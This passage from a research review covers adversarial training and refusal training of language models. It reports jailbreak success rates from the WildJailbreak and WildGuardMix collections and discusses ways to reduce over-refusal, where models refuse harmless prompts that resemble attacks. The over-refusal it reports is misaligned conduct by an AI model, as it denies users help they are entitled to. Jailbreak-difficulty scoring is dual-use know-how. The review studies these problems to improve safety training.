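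Replacing the original questions with successful attacks lowered RoBERTa's score on the original test by 32.1 points. Training on 11,300 original questions gave 70.6 percent, so the smaller training set accounts for 2.9 points of the drop. Switching to ordinary questions from the new workers lowered the score by another 19.6 points, and using successful attacks instead of those ordinary questions lowered it by the remaining 9.6. Without the new workers' ordinary questions as a control, the effect of the attacks would have appeared more than three times as large.

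Keeping only the attempts that fooled BERT skews the mix of questions in the training set. BERT was probably better at questions about dates and people, so these fooled it less often. In a test sample of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 in an equally large sample of successful attempts and 103 in a random selection of all attempts. The smaller skew may be why training on all attempts lowered the original score barely more than training on new ordinary questions did.

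Adding the attacks to the original questions almost eliminated the drop in performance on the original test, while accuracy on questions that had fooled BERT stayed near 50 percent. But the original test uses the same kind of questions as the original training set, so it did not reveal losses on other datasets. Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on twelve other question-answering datasets. Adding successful attacks lowered RoBERTa's exact-match score on ten of them compared with training on the original questions alone, whereas adding new ordinary questions raised it on eight. On TriviaQA, the score was 47.5 percent with the original questions, 38.8 percent with successful attacks added and 48.0 percent with ordinary questions added.

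### Twenty rounds of new examples

Adversarial examples may need to be numerous and varied before they help. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected data over 20 rounds for natural language inference, a task in which the model had to decide whether a statement followed from a passage. Workers wrote the statements about ten passages.

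The researchers compared three groups of workers. One saw no model, one tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and other workers checked the labels. The main test used about 1,000 statements that researchers had written without trying to fool a model, so it measured ordinary performance on difficult material.

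After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate. Its accuracy soon levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial statements kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written to fool a regularly updated model reached 84.4 percent accuracy and made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Training on statements written to fool an unchanging model gave results in between.

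Updating the opponent encouraged workers to look for new weaknesses. Their adversarial statements had more varied wording and more complex grammar than ordinary ones, and contained fewer superficial clues to the answer. When Wallace and colleagues trained a model to guess the answer without seeing the passage, it was right on 75.4 percent of the ordinary statements and 69.7 percent of the adversarial ones.

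Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but ordinary accuracy had levelled off, so spending the same money on more ordinary statements would probably not have closed the gap. The advantage carried over to another model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8 percent with the adversarial data and 83.1 percent with the ordinary data. It did not extend to two outside datasets, where all the training methods gave similar accuracy. The experiment shows that adversarial examples can improve ordinary performance on familiar passages, but not that they improve inference in general.

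### Training on small challenge sets

Even a few hundred examples can damage ordinary performance if training uses nothing else. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models already trained on ordinary data and trained them further on small challenge sets, which other researchers had designed to expose particular weaknesses. They stopped once accuracy on held-out ordinary examples had not improved for five epochs. The outcome depended on the challenge:

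| Challenge | Effect on challenge accuracy | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant "and true is true" added to the statement | Nearly all of the gap closed | Almost none |
| An irrelevant "and false is not true" added to the statement | Nearly all of the gap closed | Almost none |
| Spelling mistakes | Little change | Almost none |
| Long irrelevant text added to the passage | Little change | Almost none |
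| Reasoning about numbers | All of the gap closed | Substantial loss |
| A misleading sentence added to a passage | About 60% of the gap closed | Substantial loss |

The gap here is the difference between a model's accuracy on ordinary examples and its accuracy on challenge examples before the extra training. For the two kinds of irrelevant phrase in the first rows, the ESIM model closed over 90 percent of the gap with only 100 examples. Learning to ignore such phrases doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, which rarely contain them.

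The number problems taught the models a shortcut that did not work elsewhere. About 35 percent of them contained "more than" or "less than" in the statement, and 95 percent of those had the label "neutral", meaning that the passage neither implied nor contradicted the statement. Three simple rules could solve over 80 percent of the problems. A model could therefore do well by memorising the rules, without learning arithmetic, and then misapply them to ordinary sentences.

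The last row comes from a question-answering test in which the misleading sentence always appeared at the end of the passage. Training on 400 examples lowered the ordinary performance of a model called BiDAF by about 7 percent. The model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence, which in an ordinary passage may contain the answer. Like the prompt-injection defences that Li and colleagues studied, it learned where the attacks appeared.

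The same loss can occur in more recent language models. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes a similar experiment with RoBERTa, which judged statements about tables. Further training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved performance on difficult altered tests but lowered it on the original ones.

### Guaranteed robustness to changed words

All these experiments train on a limited number of examples, so an attacker may find others that fool the model. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) instead trained models to withstand every attack that swaps words for similar ones from a fixed list. The attacker can replace any number of words in a text, with up to eight options for each. A typical film review in the IMDB dataset has about 10³¹ possible versions, far too many to test individually.

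Jia and colleagues calculate limits on the network's output instead of testing every combination of word substitutions. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, so they find the smallest and largest value each number can take across the allowed substitutes. They carry these limits through every layer to get an upper limit on the loss for the whole review. If that limit is low enough, no allowed combination of substitutions can change the answer.

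The calculation is safe, but the ranges it gives can be too wide. Suppose a layer computes 2a − b, where the original word gives a = 1 and b = 0, and its only substitute gives a = 2 and b = 1. The output can only be 2 or 3, but the method considers a and b separately, so it allows any value from 1 to 4. This extra width can grow from layer to layer and make the network appear less robust than it is.

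Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss, L, and its calculated upper limit, U:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \left[(1-\kappa)L(\theta,x,y) + \kappa U(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

The weight κ has a similar role to β in TRADES. Jia and colleagues gradually widened the permitted changes during training, because allowing the full range from the start lowered guaranteed accuracy by 5 points.

On film reviews, an ordinary convolutional network had an accuracy of 89 percent on clean text and 7.9 percent under an attack that searched for harmful substitutions. The robust network had 81 percent on clean text and 75.0 percent under attack. The calculation guaranteed a correct answer for 74.2 percent of reviews, whatever substitutions the attacker chose. On a language-inference dataset, a simpler model's clean accuracy fell from 83 to 79 percent and its accuracy under attack rose from 40.5 to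 75.0 percent.

Jia and colleagues varied κ between 0.01 and 1 to trace a tradeoff curve for the film reviews. They compared this curve with the results of networks trained on 1 to 64 randomly altered copies of each review. The random copies made the networks somewhat more robust, but not highly robust. With four copies per review, the convolutional network reached only 35.2 percent accuracy under attack.

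The robust network classified only 86 percent of its own clean training reviews correctly, less than the ordinary network achieved on new reviews, so the lost clean accuracy was not simply a failure to generalise. Making the robust network deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter limits might, so the 8-point loss may partly reflect the pessimistic calculation. Treating all similar words as identical would be simpler but would discard too much information, because chains of similar words would put 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words, including "good" and "terrible", into one group.

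### When the extra examples cost little

The number of adversarial examples does not explain which models lost ordinary accuracy. Training on a hundred number problems lowered one model's ordinary accuracy, while training on almost 19,000 snippets from attacks did no visible harm to Redwood's classifier. Keeping ordinary examples in training matters more. In the question-answering experiment, this reduced the loss from 32.1 points to 0.9, but only on the kind of questions the researchers had kept.

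Ordinary examples matter less when what a model learns from adversarial ones also applies to ordinary text. Liu and colleagues' models could learn to ignore "and true is true" without further training on ordinary sentences, but learning to ignore the end of a passage made them worse on ordinary passages. Such shortcuts are less useful when the adversarial examples are varied, which may explain why Wallace and colleagues' adversarial data eventually produced better models than ordinary data did.

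The loss in clean performance also depends on how much robustness the training requires. Redwood's classifier only had to reject more of the contractors' attacks, and a person could still defeat it in under an hour. Jia and colleagues required correct answers under every allowed combination of substitutions, and their network could no longer fit even its clean training data well.

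## Refusal training: hard jailbreaks paired with look-alike harmless prompts

A chatbot trained only on safe replies to jailbreaks that have worked on it tends to refuse harmless prompts that resemble those jailbreaks. To reduce these refusals, Gupta and colleagues also trained on look-alikes, which are harmless prompts with the same role-play or hypothetical framing as a jailbreak.

### Scoring jailbreaks by difficulty

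Gupta and colleagues took 5,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and tried them on two of Meta's chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They sampled 64 replies to each prompt and had three automated judges label every reply. A reply counted as harmful if at least two judges labelled it so. The difficulty of a prompt p is

$$h(p) = \frac{\text{harmful replies to } p}{64}$$

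A prompt that gets 16 harmful replies scores 0.25. The score measures a prompt's effect on one model, so each model has its own list of hard prompts.

The researchers excluded 2,607 prompts because the 8B model never replied to them harmfully, so training on them would not have improved it. They also excluded five prompts that drew a harmful reply every time, which left no safe reply to train on. The other 2,388 prompts formed the training pool. For each one, the researchers randomly picked one of the model's own safe replies as the target. The pool for the 3B model had 2,488 prompts.

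Many of these jailbreaks rarely worked. In the easier half of the 8B pool, 76 percent had succeeded at most 3 times in 64. Gupta and colleagues therefore report results after training on half of each pool. They chose this cutoff after seeing how difficulty was distributed.

### Five training sets

They built five training sets for each model:

- Hardest only: the jailbreaks in order of difficulty, so that by the cutoff the model has seen the hardest half.
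- Random only: the same pool in random order.
- Control: plain harmless prompts with the model's own replies.
- Hardest plus look-alikes: the hardest-only sequence, with one look-alike after each jailbreak.
- Random plus look-alikes: the random-only sequence, with the same look-alikes in the same places.

The look-alikes also came from WildJailbreak. The researchers sampled four replies to each prompt and dropped the prompt if all four were refusals. With the 8B model, this removed about 9 percent of the prompts. The model refused 17.5 percent of the time overall, so if refusals had been spread evenly, only about 0.1 percent of prompts would have drawn four refusals. The refusals were concentrated on certain prompts, and the filter removed the look-alikes that the model most needed to learn to answer.

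Gupta and colleagues trained on each file in order, without shuffling. The first 1,000 prompts of the hardest-only set and the first 2,000 of the mixed set therefore contain the same 1,000 jailbreaks, in the same order and with the same target replies, and differ only in the look-alikes added to the mixed set. Because the mixed run is twice as long, they compared it with a control run of the same length.

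### What the look-alikes changed

The next table gives the 8B results. WildGuardMix is a second collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and none of the jailbreaks or look-alikes used in training came from it.

| Training set | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, WildGuardMix | Look-alikes refused, WildJailbreak | Look-alikes refused, WildGuardMix | Plain harmless prompts refused |
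|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 4.7% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest only | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random only | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Control, double length | 13.6% | 5.0% | 30.5% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| Hardest plus look-alikes | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random plus look-alikes | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

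Training on the hardest jailbreaks alone cut successful WildJailbreak attacks by more than four-fifths, but the model then refused most harmless look-alikes and almost a third of plain harmless prompts. Adding one look-alike for each jailbreak lowered the refusal rate on WildJailbreak look-alikes by 35 percentage points and raised the attack success rate by 3. Most developers would probably accept that exchange, but Gupta and colleagues go too far in calling the mixed sets strictly better trade-offs, because models trained on them resist fewer attacks.

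The results on WildGuardMix are less encouraging. The hardest-plus-look-alikes model was barely safer than the original, at 2.9 percent against 3.2, and the random-plus-look-alikes model was slightly less safe than the original. Both were still somewhat safer than the double-length control, which had 5.0 percent. The reduction in false refusals also carried over only partly to WildGuardMix. The random-plus-look-alikes model refused no more WildJailbreak look-alikes than the control did, but its refusal rate on WildGuardMix look-alikes was 16 percentage points higher than the control's.

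The rise in refusals of plain harmless prompts may matter most, because these prompts far outnumber jailbreaks in ordinary use. Even with look-alikes in the mix, the 8B model refused about three times as many plain harmless prompts as before. Other developers add plain instructions to limit this kind of problem, but the mixed sets contained none.

False refusals rose more in the smaller model. Adding look-alikes to its training data reversed less of the rise on look-alike prompts than in the 8B model, but somewhat more of the rise on plain harmless ones:

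| Training set (3B model) | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Look-alikes refused, WildJailbreak | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Control | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hardest only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random only | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Control, double length | 15.7% | 15.2% | 3.9% |
| Hardest plus look-alikes | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
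| Random plus look-alikes | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that telling harmless look-alikes from real jailbreaks takes capacity that the smaller model lacks. The control run lowered attack success from 20.1 to 11.8 percent with no jailbreaks in its training data, so a comparison with the original 3B model overstates the effect of the jailbreak data.

When the training data included look-alikes, training on the hardest half of the jailbreaks allowed about 3 points fewer successful WildJailbreak attacks than training on a random half, but led to 14 to 19 points more refusals of WildJailbreak look-alikes. This held for both models. Gupta and colleagues think the easier jailbreaks in the random half may teach finer distinctions. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the hardest half was also ordered from hardest to easiest, while the random half was shuffled. Hard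 prompts may instead simply push the model further towards refusing, as a larger loss weight would.

All these figures come from two small models of one family. The same automated judges selected the training replies and scored the tests.

### How close the harmless prompts must be

Small numbers of borderline examples had already worked in an earlier experiment. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) noticed that refusals in safety data almost always come in the first few words. A model trained on such data learns to refuse only at the start, so it tends to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. Their method, decoupled refusal training, shows the model partial harmful answers and trains it to break off with a refusal at any point. The loss excludes the harmful words, so the model does not learn to produce them.

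On Llama-3-70B, this cut the average success rate of six attacks from 70.6 percent with ordinary safety training to 8.8 percent. False refusals on XSTest, a hand-written set of safe prompts that sound unsafe, rose from 18.8 to 64.0 percent. Yuan and colleagues then added 200 XSTest examples to more than 60,000 others. False refusals fell to 18.0 percent, but attack success rose to 13.2 percent. They tested on the rest of XSTest, so the drop in false refusals may be smaller on look-alikes written by other people.

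In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain why such examples help. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts, and training teaches the model to associate those parts with refusal too. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes the phrase "can you help me" and the task of making a video. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove the harm from harmful training requests while keeping everything else. An uncensored Llama 3 model refused 3.6 percent of the rewritten requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone.

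They then used 248 such rewrites as the harmless half of the training data and compared them with about 22,000 general instructions in the same role. With the rewrites, the model refused 21 percent of ordinary user questions instead of 57 percent, but attack success on one test rose from 1.4 to 8.0 percent. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the rewrites, because the model trained with general instructions refused 96 percent of school maths problems, a far worse failure than such data usually produces.

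Another of their tests is more informative because it derives all the harmless prompts from the same harmful requests and varies only how closely they resemble those requests. Refusals of ordinary questions rose from 21 to 55 percent when the rewrites dropped one detail of the original request, and to 60 percent when they could drop any number. Attack success fell from 8.0 to about 4 percent in both cases. Closer look-alikes therefore prevent more refusals of harmless requests but weaken the defence slightly more.

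The same pattern appears in another model family. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone raised false refusals on XSTest from 2 to 74 percent, although XSTest is not about politics. The researchers also generated pairs of prompts on the same political topic, one harmful and one harmless. In a separate comparison, adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts, about an eighth of the training data, cut false refusals on new pairs from 32.9 to 4.2 percent. Refusals of the harmful prompts in those pairs fell from 91.9 to 87.7 percent. The same generator produced the training and test pairs, and the researchers had not fully checked them for near-duplicates.

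The source of the harmless answers may also matter. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with Qwen's own, after checking that these were not refusals, false refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2 to 5.2 percent, though unsafe replies rose modestly. Gupta and colleagues found false refusals even though they trained on the model's own replies, so outside answers do not explain their result.

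### Separating the two kinds of prompt inside the model

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces false refusals to similarity inside the model. A training step on one prompt, x, also changes the model's behaviour on another, x′. If the step teaches a refusal, then approximately

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where K measures how far the same parameter changes affect the outputs for both prompts. The researchers estimated K for small samples of harmful prompts, look-alikes and ordinary prompts. It was high between harmful prompts and look-alikes and stayed about the same throughout safety training, so each new refusal of a harmful prompt also made refusals of look-alikes more likely.

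Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before safety training:

1. Take 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts.
2. Train the model to give the two kinds different internal representations at a middle layer, with all later layers frozen.
3. Carry out ordinary safety training on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals.

The look-alikes don't need answers, because the first stage only separates them from harmful prompts. The table compares this method with ordinary safety training, and with ordinary training that also includes the look-alikes and suitable answers. Each cell gives the share of look-alikes answered on OR-Bench, a separate test set, then the share of harmful prompts that received a safe reply.

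| Model | Ordinary safety training | Look-alikes added to the data | Contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% / 72% | 69% / 77% | 83% / 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% / 95% | 53% / 95% | 71% / 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% / 93% | 59% / 91% | 85% / 91% |

With contrastive refinement, models answered many more look-alikes with little or no loss of safety, but they lost some general ability. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45 to 39 percent. The middle column also shows results for a weak version of the look-alike remedy, since look-alikes made up only about 1 percent of the data, compared with half in the mixed sets of Gupta and colleagues.

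Contrastive refinement's advantage over plain fine-tuning mostly disappears when look-alikes make up a larger share of the data. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, retrained three older models on 500 examples, a fifth of them look-alikes with helpful answers. Compared with plain fine-tuning on such data, contrastive refinement led the models to answer 3 to 7 points more of the hard OR-Bench prompts. On XSTest, it raised one model's score by 1 point and lowered the other two by 5 and 9 points. It also lowered general knowledge scores by up to 3 points. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so the test isn't neutral.

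They also ask why models still refuse look-alikes after training with the correct answers. Refusals resemble one another, so the gradients from harmful examples point in similar directions and add up. Gradients from helpful answers vary more. Chen and colleagues found that the combined pull of the harmful examples agreed more with refusing a look-alike than with answering it. Their method finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes the part of each look-alike's gradient, g, that lies along them:

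$$\tilde{g} = g - Pg$$

Here P projects a gradient onto those ten directions. The harmful examples keep their full gradients, and an extra loss term pushes the representations of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart. Llama-2-7B trained this way answered 77 percent of hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 66 percent after plain fine-tuning. On OKTest, a set of look-alikes not used in training, it answered 97 percent, compared with 92 percent. Safety scores stayed about the same.

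### Training on reasons instead of refusal phrases

If refusals cause trouble because they are so alike, rewriting them should help. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the usual reply to a harmful request into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that follows. They fine-tuned models with no previous chat training on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the replies to the harmful ones. The table shows the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered properly.

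| Reply to harmful requests in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then reason | 39% | 49% |
| Refusal phrase only | 48% | 56% |
| Reason, then refusal phrase | 60% | 60% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 83% |

A single sentence of reasons, about as long as a refusal phrase, kept most of the gain, so the gain did not come from longer replies.

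Removing the phrase had little effect on safety. Llama's average rate of harmful compliance across four sets of jailbreaks and other harmful prompts was 20 percent with reasons only and 21 percent with the phrase and reasons. On one set of direct harmful requests, compliance rose from 2 to 6 percent under one automated judge and from 0 to 2 percent under another. These models were still fairly easy to attack. Kim and Kim did not test whether reasons alone would prevent the false refusals that come from training on hard jailbreaks.

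They argue that a fixed opening lets the model link risky words directly to refusal, without working out what the user wants. Three further experiments on Llama support this. In one, every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", and the model answered only 44 percent of the safe prompts, almost as few as with a refusal phrase. In another, which used fifteen differently worded refusal phrases, it answered 55 percent, more than with one fixed phrase but still well below the rate with reasons alone.

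In the third experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal phrase only where the harmful request contained a particular word, about 51 of the 256 cases. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88 percent, while questions containing "kill", "drug" or "steal" were almost unaffected. The drop was smaller for "kill", at 6 percentage points. For "money", answers fell by 24 points, but they fell by 18 even when the phrase was attached to a different word, so most of that drop had another cause.

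## Refusal training: how much general data to keep

Besides harmless look-alikes, refusal training data includes general instructions, such as requests for a summary or a translation, which developers add so that the model's everyday behaviour does not drift. Researchers call these ordinary examples a retain set. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tested how large a share of the training data the retain set should be.

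Manacá, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, refused only about 1 to 3 percent of harmful requests after training on 291,223 instruction-following examples. Menezes and colleagues then trained it on a mix of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general instructions.

In an early recipe, about 49 percent of the examples were general. To strengthen refusals, the researchers raised the number of harmful requests behind the training data from 50 to 465, which gave them 1,539 refusals. They left the general examples at 200, so the general share fell to 10.6 percent. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50 percent. Two further versions brought it down:

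| Version | Helpful examples | General examples | General share | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 145 | 1,700 | 48.7% | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

Version 3 restored the general share but still refused some requests it should have answered, such as how to help a friend in crisis. For version 4, the researchers added more helpful examples and repeated good answers to such requests.

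### Varying the general share from 10 to 60 percent

Menezes and colleagues then varied only the amount of general data. They kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples, and trained six models with general data making up 10 to 60 percent of the mix. The table leaves out the 20 percent model, which refused every harmful request and had an over-refusal rate between those of its neighbours. The last column gives the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for over-refusal, calculated from the counts.

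| General share | General examples (approximate) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Interval for over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 19–49% |
| 30% | 780 | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 (14.7%) | 6–30% |
| 40% | 1,210 | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 (8.8%) | 3–23% |
| 50% | 1,820 | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 (5.9%) | 2–19% |
| 60% | 2,730 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 (11.8%) | 5–27% |

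The fall in over-refusal from the 10 percent mix to the 50 percent mix is probably real, since their intervals don't quite overlap. The rise at 60 percent comes from two prompts. Detecting a difference of that size four times out of five would take about 360 harmless prompts per mix if each mix were tested on different prompts. The test of harmful requests is even weaker. A model that refuses 16 out of 16 could have a true refusal rate as low as 81 percent, and one that refuses 14 out of 16 could have a rate as high as 96 percent.

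Version 4 gives a rough idea of how much results vary between nearly identical runs. Its mix had only about 120 fewer general examples than the 50 percent mix, yet it refused four of the harmless prompts instead of two. This difference is as large as the one between the 50 and 60 percent mixes.

Menezes and colleagues recommend a general share of 40 percent and say that 40 to 50 percent works better than the extremes on both measures. However, the model trained on the 10 percent mix refused more harmful requests than those trained on the 40 and 50 percent mixes. They also score each mix by the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones not refused. The 40 percent mix scores 92.5, the 30 percent mix 92.1, the 60 percent mix 90.9 and the 50 percent mix 90.7, a spread of less than two points. The researchers call the result exploratory because they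 trained only once on each mix and used so few test prompts.

They did test version 4 on larger sets, where it refused 97.2 percent of 218 harmful requests (interval 94.1 to 98.7) and 9.2 percent of 184 harmless ones (5.8 to 14.3). After refusal training, version 4's average score on classification tasks was almost unchanged, but its score on a strict instruction-following test fell from 27.8 to 22.2 percent.

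### Share, amount and length of training

The scan doesn't isolate the effect of the general share, because the researchers added general examples without removing any others. Raising that share from 10 to 60 percent increased the total from about 2,020 to 4,550 examples and reduced refusals from 76 to 34 percent of the mix. Each model went through its data three times, so training on the 60 percent mix also lasted more than twice as long. Over-refusal could have fallen because refusals made up less of the data, because the general examples were more varied, or because training lasted longer.

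Two more runs could help separate these explanations. One would repeat the same 200 general examples until they filled half the mix, which would raise their share without adding variety. The other would stop the 60 percent run after as many training steps as the 10 percent run took.

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, provide some evidence that longer training can raise or lower over-refusal even when the share of harmless examples stays the same. They trained five models on mixes of harmless examples and refusals, and saved copies during training. With the harmless share fixed at 70 percent, over-refusal in ALLaM fell from 40 percent after 50 steps to 19 percent after 200, while in Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 26 to 40 percent over the same period.

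Their main experiment varied the share of harmless training data and tested each mix on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts in Arabic. With this many prompts, sampling error in the over-refusal rate is below one percentage point, but the automated judge agreed with human labels only 89 percent of the time. Each cell gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful prompts refused.

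| Model | Before training | 70% harmless data | 95% harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4% / 86.2% | 28.1% / 94.7% | 17.7% / 92.4% |
| Fanar | 28.8% / 74.7% | 14.9% / 88.2% (at 75%) | 8.6% / 79.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 35.9% / 95.5% | 26.1% / 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 35.3% / 96.3% | 22.6% / 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 30.6% / 96.0% | 18.8% / 92.0% |

Raising the harmless share to 95 percent lowered over-refusal by 6 to 13 points in every model, but also lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 2 to 9 points. Over-refusal did not turn upward as it did in the Manacá scan, although that scan covered a lower range of shares. Training on refusals alone caused far more over-refusal. Three of the models refused more than 80 percent of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30.

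No single share of harmless data suited all five models. Fanar improved on both measures at every share tested, but Llama and the two Qwen models refused at least twice as many harmless prompts as before, even with 95 percent harmless data. Zbib and colleagues did not keep the total amount of training equal across shares, so their sweep has the same weakness as the Manacá scan.

Another way to separate the effects of proportion and amount is to change only the amount. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained models on entire safety datasets and on random samples of 2,400 examples from them. One dataset, TRIDENT-Edge, has 19,000 examples, all of them harmful requests with safe replies. Using the whole dataset instead of the sample lowered average over-refusal on five test sets from 52 to 49 percent in a Llama 3.1 model,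 but raised it from 35 to 40 percent in Qwen3.5-9B. An eightfold increase in data therefore had a fairly small effect on over-refusal.

Changing the composition had a larger effect. Li and colleagues combined 1,200 harmful requests from the same dataset with 1,200 harmless prompts rewritten to sound dangerous. With the total still at 2,400, over-refusal fell from 52 to 28 percent in Llama and from 35 to 16 percent in Qwen. Unsafe replies roughly doubled, from 2.3 to 4.4 percent in Llama and from 5.1 to 9.7 percent in Qwen.

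### Why other experiments give different advice

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) advise developers not to mix in any harmless data. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two replies to the same prompt. Their safety data, from the Egida collection, paired a safe reply to each jailbreak with an unsafe one. They combined these pairs with general preference data in five proportions, from none to all. Every mix that included general data left the models more vulnerable to attack than safety data alone.

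That test measured only attack success. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured over-refusal separately, in models trained without general data. After about 4,000 examples, Llama-3.1-70B refused more than 20 percent of safe prompts that sounded harmful. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35 percent of the main test set and 70 percent of a harder one, while Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate remained stable even with 100,000. General data might have prevented the increase in the Llama models, but the researchers did not test this. Their advice therefore suits only developers whose sole concern is attack success.

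Meta's report on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), seems to support the opposite conclusion, that adding safety data barely reduces helpfulness. Meta used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores the chatbot's replies. Over six runs, Meta kept the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and raised the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. The average safety score improved greatly, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same.

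General data never fell below about 90 percent of Meta's mix, so the experiment did not cover most of the range in which Manacá's over-refusal changed. An average helpfulness score can also hide a problem with rare prompts. As safety data increased, false refusals of ordinary prompts rose from 0.006 percent (one prompt) to 0.05 percent (eight prompts). On 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, they rose from 15 to 27 percent. The models with the most safety data refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, or to write jokes for a comedy roast. The model trained on a tenth of the safety data wrote the jokes.

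Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere For AI also measured general quality instead of over-refusal. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), they built three mixes to train Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model. The next table combines the sizes of these mixes with results from their follow-up, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024). In the last two columns, the first figure is for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good replies, and the second is for DPO. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the new model's reply to the original model's.

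| Mix | Safety examples | General examples | Reduction in harmful replies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% safety | 0 | 60,000 | 41.4% / 39.2% | 70.0% / 70.7% |
| 15% safety | 5,457 | 30,000 | 56.6% / 54.7% | 67.4% / 71.0% |
| 100% safety | 5,457 | 0 | 64.4% / 68.2% | 64.8% / 75.0% |

With supervised fine-tuning, replacing general data with safety data lowered the win rate by about 5 points. With DPO, the model trained only on safety data had the highest win rate, although the researchers had expected such training to harm general performance. The test used 200 general prompts translated into six languages, so differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance. It also had no set of harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, so a model could have a high win rate and still refuse many harmless requests.

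The win rate did not reflect at least one other loss. When Aya was trained on the 15 percent mix, its score for translating into English fell from 37.8 to 32.5 with supervised fine-tuning and to 29.5 with DPO. Aakanksha and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of translation examples in the training data, so general data may protect only the abilities it covers.

In the follow-up, Aakanksha and colleagues also tried an alternative to mixing data. They trained one model on general data and another on safety data, then blended their parameters. With DPO, the best-balanced blend reduced harmful replies by 57.8 percent and had a win rate of 78.0 percent, beating the 15 percent mix on both measures. The comparison gave blending an advantage, because they tried several blending weights but only one data mix between the two extremes. The models they blended had also trained on twice as much general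 data as the 15 percent mix contained.

### When the best share depends on the model and its task

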